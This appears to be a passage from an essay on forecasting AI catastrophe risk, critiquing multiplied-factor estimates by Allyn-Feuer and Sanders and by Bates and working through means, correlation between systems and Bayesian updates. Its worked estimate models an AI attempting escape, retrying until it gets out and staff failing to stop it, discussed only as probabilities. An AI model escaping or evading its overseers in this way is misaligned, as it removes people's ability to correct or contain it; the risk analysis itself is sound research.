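In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a longer product, with ten factors, to estimate the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. Their result is 0.4%.

| Factor (by 2043) | Probability | What events by late 2026 can show |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | Partly checkable, from tests and real work |
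| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | Partly checkable, from how much practice they need in the physical world |
| AI equal to one worker costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | Checkable for work AI can already do |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Checkable from prices and sales |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Checkable from factory output and construction |
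| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Checkable only for the years so far |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | The same |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | The same |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | The same |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | The same |

None of these conditions has to be met before 2043, so evidence available by late 2026 can only change their probabilities. The last five have a 38% chance of all holding. Nothing had derailed AI progress by late 2026, when the time horizons in METR's tests were still doubling every few months. If the risk of derailment is spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three and a half raises the 38% to about 45%, and the overall estimate only from 0.40% to 0.47%.

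The longer time horizons are also a reason to raise the 60% for algorithms, but raising it to 100% would bring the total only to 0.67%. Someone would have to give 100% to each of the first three factors to reach 10%. The 16% for running costs is the best factor to watch because it is the smallest and people can measure those costs as prices change.

A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the paper, thought that evidence available in 2023 already contradicted the cost estimate. The estimate relies on a comparison with the brain, and the commenter took this to imply that matching human vision would take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used. Yet programs already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they didn't hold several of the beliefs attributed to them, and that they expected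 AI to beat people at some tasks long before it could do all of them cheaply.

The same commenter called the list "unnecessarily conjunctive", since doing very well on one factor can make up for doing badly on another. For example, very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips. If you roll five dice, the chance that all five land on 4 or more is 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. The reply was that the ten probabilities are conditional, so each takes the earlier successes into account. This answers the objection that the estimate assumes independence, but it doesn't fully answer the point about substitutes. The commenter did concede that the section on costs considers algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

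In the same exchange, the defence of the low total was that "it's precisely our uncertainty about the future which leads to a small product". Being unsure about ten things is an odd reason to be 99.6% sure that the outcome won't happen, and the reasoning works only if all ten are necessary for it.

A critic of catastrophe scenarios also can't use the 0.4% as a ceiling on the risk before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set their bar well above AI that is superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven in ability. Either might be able to do enormous harm even if it couldn't teach swimming or drive a lorry.

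### Bates and the 1.6%

Carlsmith reports a range in a footnote. The range is the main subject of Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which estimates the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, assuming someone builds one. Bates was one of the winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers for each premise gives 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the picks together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method in 2018 to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

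The artificial forecasts were very lopsided, because a single low pick makes the product low, whatever the other picks are. Four picks of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth pick of 100% doesn't change that. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the *geometric mean* of these forecasts. For two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so the geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while their ordinary average is about 5%.

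#### Why the mean is the one to use

Several commenters on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* objected to its headline estimate of 1.6%. One pointed out that if you think the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, your probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 18%. The same commenter noted that 7.6% of the artificial forecasts put the risk above 35%. Those forecasts alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the average (7.6% × 35%), so the probability of catastrophe can't be 1.6%.

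This objection is right. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the expected risk, which is the mean, and a few very bad possibilities can make the mean much higher than the median. Bates puts the simple average at perhaps 15%, and one reader gives it as 9.7%. If the computer picked the answers independently, the average should be close to 18.7%, because the average of a product of independent numbers equals the product of their averages. It isn't clear why these figures differ, but even the lowest is six times the headline figure.

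Bates answered with an analogy. Suppose you think your house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that any house wired by Smith has a 50% chance and any other house about 1%. Bates says your house's risk is therefore not 10%, and the sensible thing is to find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for investigating, but until you find out, an insurer who knows no more than you do will still charge you for a 10% risk.

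Picking each answer separately also makes the method "incredibly brittle" when the factors are correlated, as Bates admits. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to all six premises and another gives 30% to all six. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks each answer at random from one of the two forecasters, the average falls below 5%, because most of the mixtures contain a few 30%s. In Bates's survey the effect on the average seems to have been small, since people who estimated the total directly averaged 23.2%.

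The median of the twelve totals from Carlsmith's reviewers is about 3%, while the mean is about 17%. Kokotajlo and Soares account for about 70% of that mean. The choice between median and mean is less clear here, because combining other people's opinions is different from averaging over your own uncertainty. Some forecasters say that a geometric mean of the odds has a better record for combining opinions, and you may have reasons to trust some reviewers more than others. But once you have decided how likely each possibility is, the mean is the right way to combine them.

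### A worked estimate

The rest of the figures in this section are illustrations, and anyone can replace them.

A critic might list eight engineering conditions for an AI catastrophe, such as no crash, no deadlock, no corrupted data and no engineer who follows up an alert. If the critic gives each a probability of 50% and multiplies the probabilities, the result is 0.4%.

Now restructure the list for a single AI system, with each probability conditional on the ones before it:

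- The system attempts an escape: 50%.
- It eventually gets out and keeps running, allowing for retries: 20%.
- Nobody able to stop it does so in time: 30%.
- It goes on to cause a catastrophe that the world can't contain: 10%.

The 20% comes from the retry formula, assuming each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of preventing any further attempts. The four probabilities multiply to 0.3%, slightly less than the critic's answer.

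Correcting the method doesn't necessarily raise the final estimate. Merging the engineering faults and allowing for retries made the estimated probability of escape much higher. But the critic's list left out whether an escaped AI could cause a catastrophe, and adding that condition brought the final estimate back down.

The method still matters, because the same evidence changes the two estimates by different amounts. Suppose a test shows convincingly that an AI can copy itself to a new server without a crash, a deadlock or corrupted data. The critic would have to change three of the eight conditions from 50% to nearly 100%, and the total would rise eightfold, to 3%. In the restructured version, the test might raise the 20% to 50% and the total to 0.75%, so someone using the critic's list would probably overreact to the result.

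### One system or twenty

The 0.3% covers one system. If twenty systems run the same risk independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.003)²⁰ ≈ 5.8%

If either all twenty systems fail or none do, the estimate stays at 0.3%. The true figure is probably in between and depends on which factors the systems share.

| What is the same for all twenty systems | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
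|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8% |
| Whether an unstopped escape leads to catastrophe | 4.6% |
| That, and whether the response fails | 2.6% |
| Both of those, and whether the AIs attempt an escape | 1.5% |
| Everything | 0.3% |

The 10% for the last step could mean that one unstopped escape in ten would end in catastrophe, depending on luck. It could also mean that you are 90% sure no AI of this kind could ever defeat humanity. Under the second meaning, having twenty systems instead of one doesn't raise the 10%, because either all of them could defeat humanity or none could. Many people who give a low number here probably have the second meaning in mind, so the top row would overstate their estimate of the risk.

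The estimate also depends on what counts as a system. Twenty copies of one model belong near the bottom of the table, since copies tend to act alike, as most of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Models from different companies belong higher up, although they aren't fully independent either, because the companies hire the same people and their researchers read the same papers. Companies also keep releasing new models, and twenty could be the number released in one year or in ten.

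An estimate for the whole world shouldn't go through this calculation again. Carlsmith's fifth premise already adds up the power-seeking of all the systems, so multiplying his 5% by a number of systems would count them twice. The survey model, however, assumes that only one AGI ever exists, which Bates lists as a weakness. Anyone reporting a number should say whether it covers one system or the whole world, and how much dependence it assumes.

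### Which factor moves the result

In a product, doubling any factor doubles the total, so the factor that matters most is the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. The table changes one factor of the worked estimate at a time.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 20% | 50% | 90% | 0.12% to 0.54% |
| Eventual escape | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.03% to 0.75% |
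| Failed response | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 0.015% to 1.2% |

The last factor can change the total 80-fold, while the probability that AIs try to escape changes it less than fivefold. The most valuable evidence would therefore be about what an escaped AI could do to the world and what people could do about it. Bates reaches much the same conclusion from the survey. Self-described experts were more worried than other respondents mainly because they put the probability of an AI becoming powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone at 76% on average, while the others gave it roughly even odds.

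The total is 0.0002% if all four factors take their low values and 11% if they all take their high values. These extremes are worth reporting only if a single cause could push all four factors in the same direction, as a sudden jump in AI ability might.

Here too, the mean is the right number to use. Someone who thinks 0.5% and 40% are equally likely values for the last factor should use about 20%, even though the 10% in the table looks like a reasonable compromise. This change doubles the total to 0.6%.

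Varying the values of the factors doesn't test whether the list of factors is right. One commenter on Bates's essay suggested building several models, some that need many conditions together and some in which any of several failures is enough, then averaging their results according to how much you trust each one. Suppose you give 80% to the worked estimate being roughly right and 20% to it missing something that puts the risk at 5%. The average is 1.2%, and most of that comes from the part you haven't modelled. Better models may not be available soon. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines one argument for extinction and lists the features a formal model would need in order to test it, such as other agents that react flexibly to what the AI does. It concludes that a model with all of these features may be too complicated to analyse.

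### Estimating it a second way

Suppose the person who estimated 0.3% checks it using only two conditions. They give a 1% chance that the system ever does harm its developer can't contain, and a 10% chance that such harm leads to catastrophe, which multiply to 0.1%. Both estimates include the same final 10%, so the conflict is between the 1% and the 3% that comes from multiplying the first three factors of the original estimate (50% × 20% × 30%).

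It's better to look for the reason the two totals differ than to average them, which would leave the mistake in place. Perhaps the 30% for a failed response included slow responses that would still have worked, and 10% is more accurate, in which case both lists give 0.1%. Or perhaps the 1% was based only on incidents that companies have published, and it should be 3%.

Carlsmith did this with a shorter list of three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from his longer list. The shorter list should give an answer at least as high, because it leaves out the premise about strong incentives and so covers every case the longer one does and some others. Raising the last premise from 20% to about 23% would remove the inconsistency. He says that small differences like this are noise, which is fair, but comparing the two lists would also reveal a large one.

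Two estimates can also differ because they answer different questions. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument would happen by 2070. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. Both estimates can be right, because the second covers another 130 years.

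### Saying in advance what would change it

People are good at explaining afterwards why an event confirmed what they already thought. This is harder to do if they wrote down beforehand which observation would change which factor, and by how much.

Suppose the 30% chance of a failed response comes from uncertainty about the developer. You think there is a 60% chance that its staff are well prepared and would fail to stop an escape 10% of the time, and a 40% chance that they are badly prepared and would fail 60% of the time. The weighted average is 30%. The developer then holds a surprise drill in which testers stage a realistic escape.

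If the staff fail the drill, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that they are well prepared:

(60% × 10%) / 30% = 20%

The chance that they would fail in a real escape is now 20% × 10% + 80% × 60% = 50%, and the total rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If they pass, the probability that they are well prepared rises to 77%, the chance of failure falls to 21%, and the total falls to about 0.2%.

Before the drill, there is a 30% chance of ending up at 50% and a 70% chance of ending up at 21%, which averages out to the original 30%. Any honest forecast must balance in this way. Someone who expects to become more worried whatever the result should be more worried already. Likewise, a critic who would treat a passed drill as reassuring and a failed one as irrelevant should already be less worried.

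A drill's result could change the estimates for other factors too. Staff who miss a staged escape would probably also miss failed attempts, which would give an AI more retries and raise the 20% estimate for eventual escape. A second failed drill the next day would add less evidence than if the two were independent, since the same tired team might have caused both failures.

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One group's estimates averaged 20% and the other's averaged 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group's estimates changed much during the study, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap.

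In 2022 the institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to predict how well language models would do on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The models did better than either group expected. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

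Under Bayes' rule, trust should shift towards whichever group gave the higher probability to what happened. The experts' figures are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 17 to 1 if the three results were independent, but one cause, the unexpectedly fast progress of language models, probably explains all of them. In that case they are closer to a single piece of evidence at 2 or 3 to 1. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, many of them about other subjects.

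These results are mainly evidence about how soon capable AI will arrive. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report already gave that a higher probability than he did. Their total was low because they gave low probabilities to the later premises, about damage on a huge scale and a permanent loss of power. We can't tell from a test of mathematics or reading who is right about those premises.
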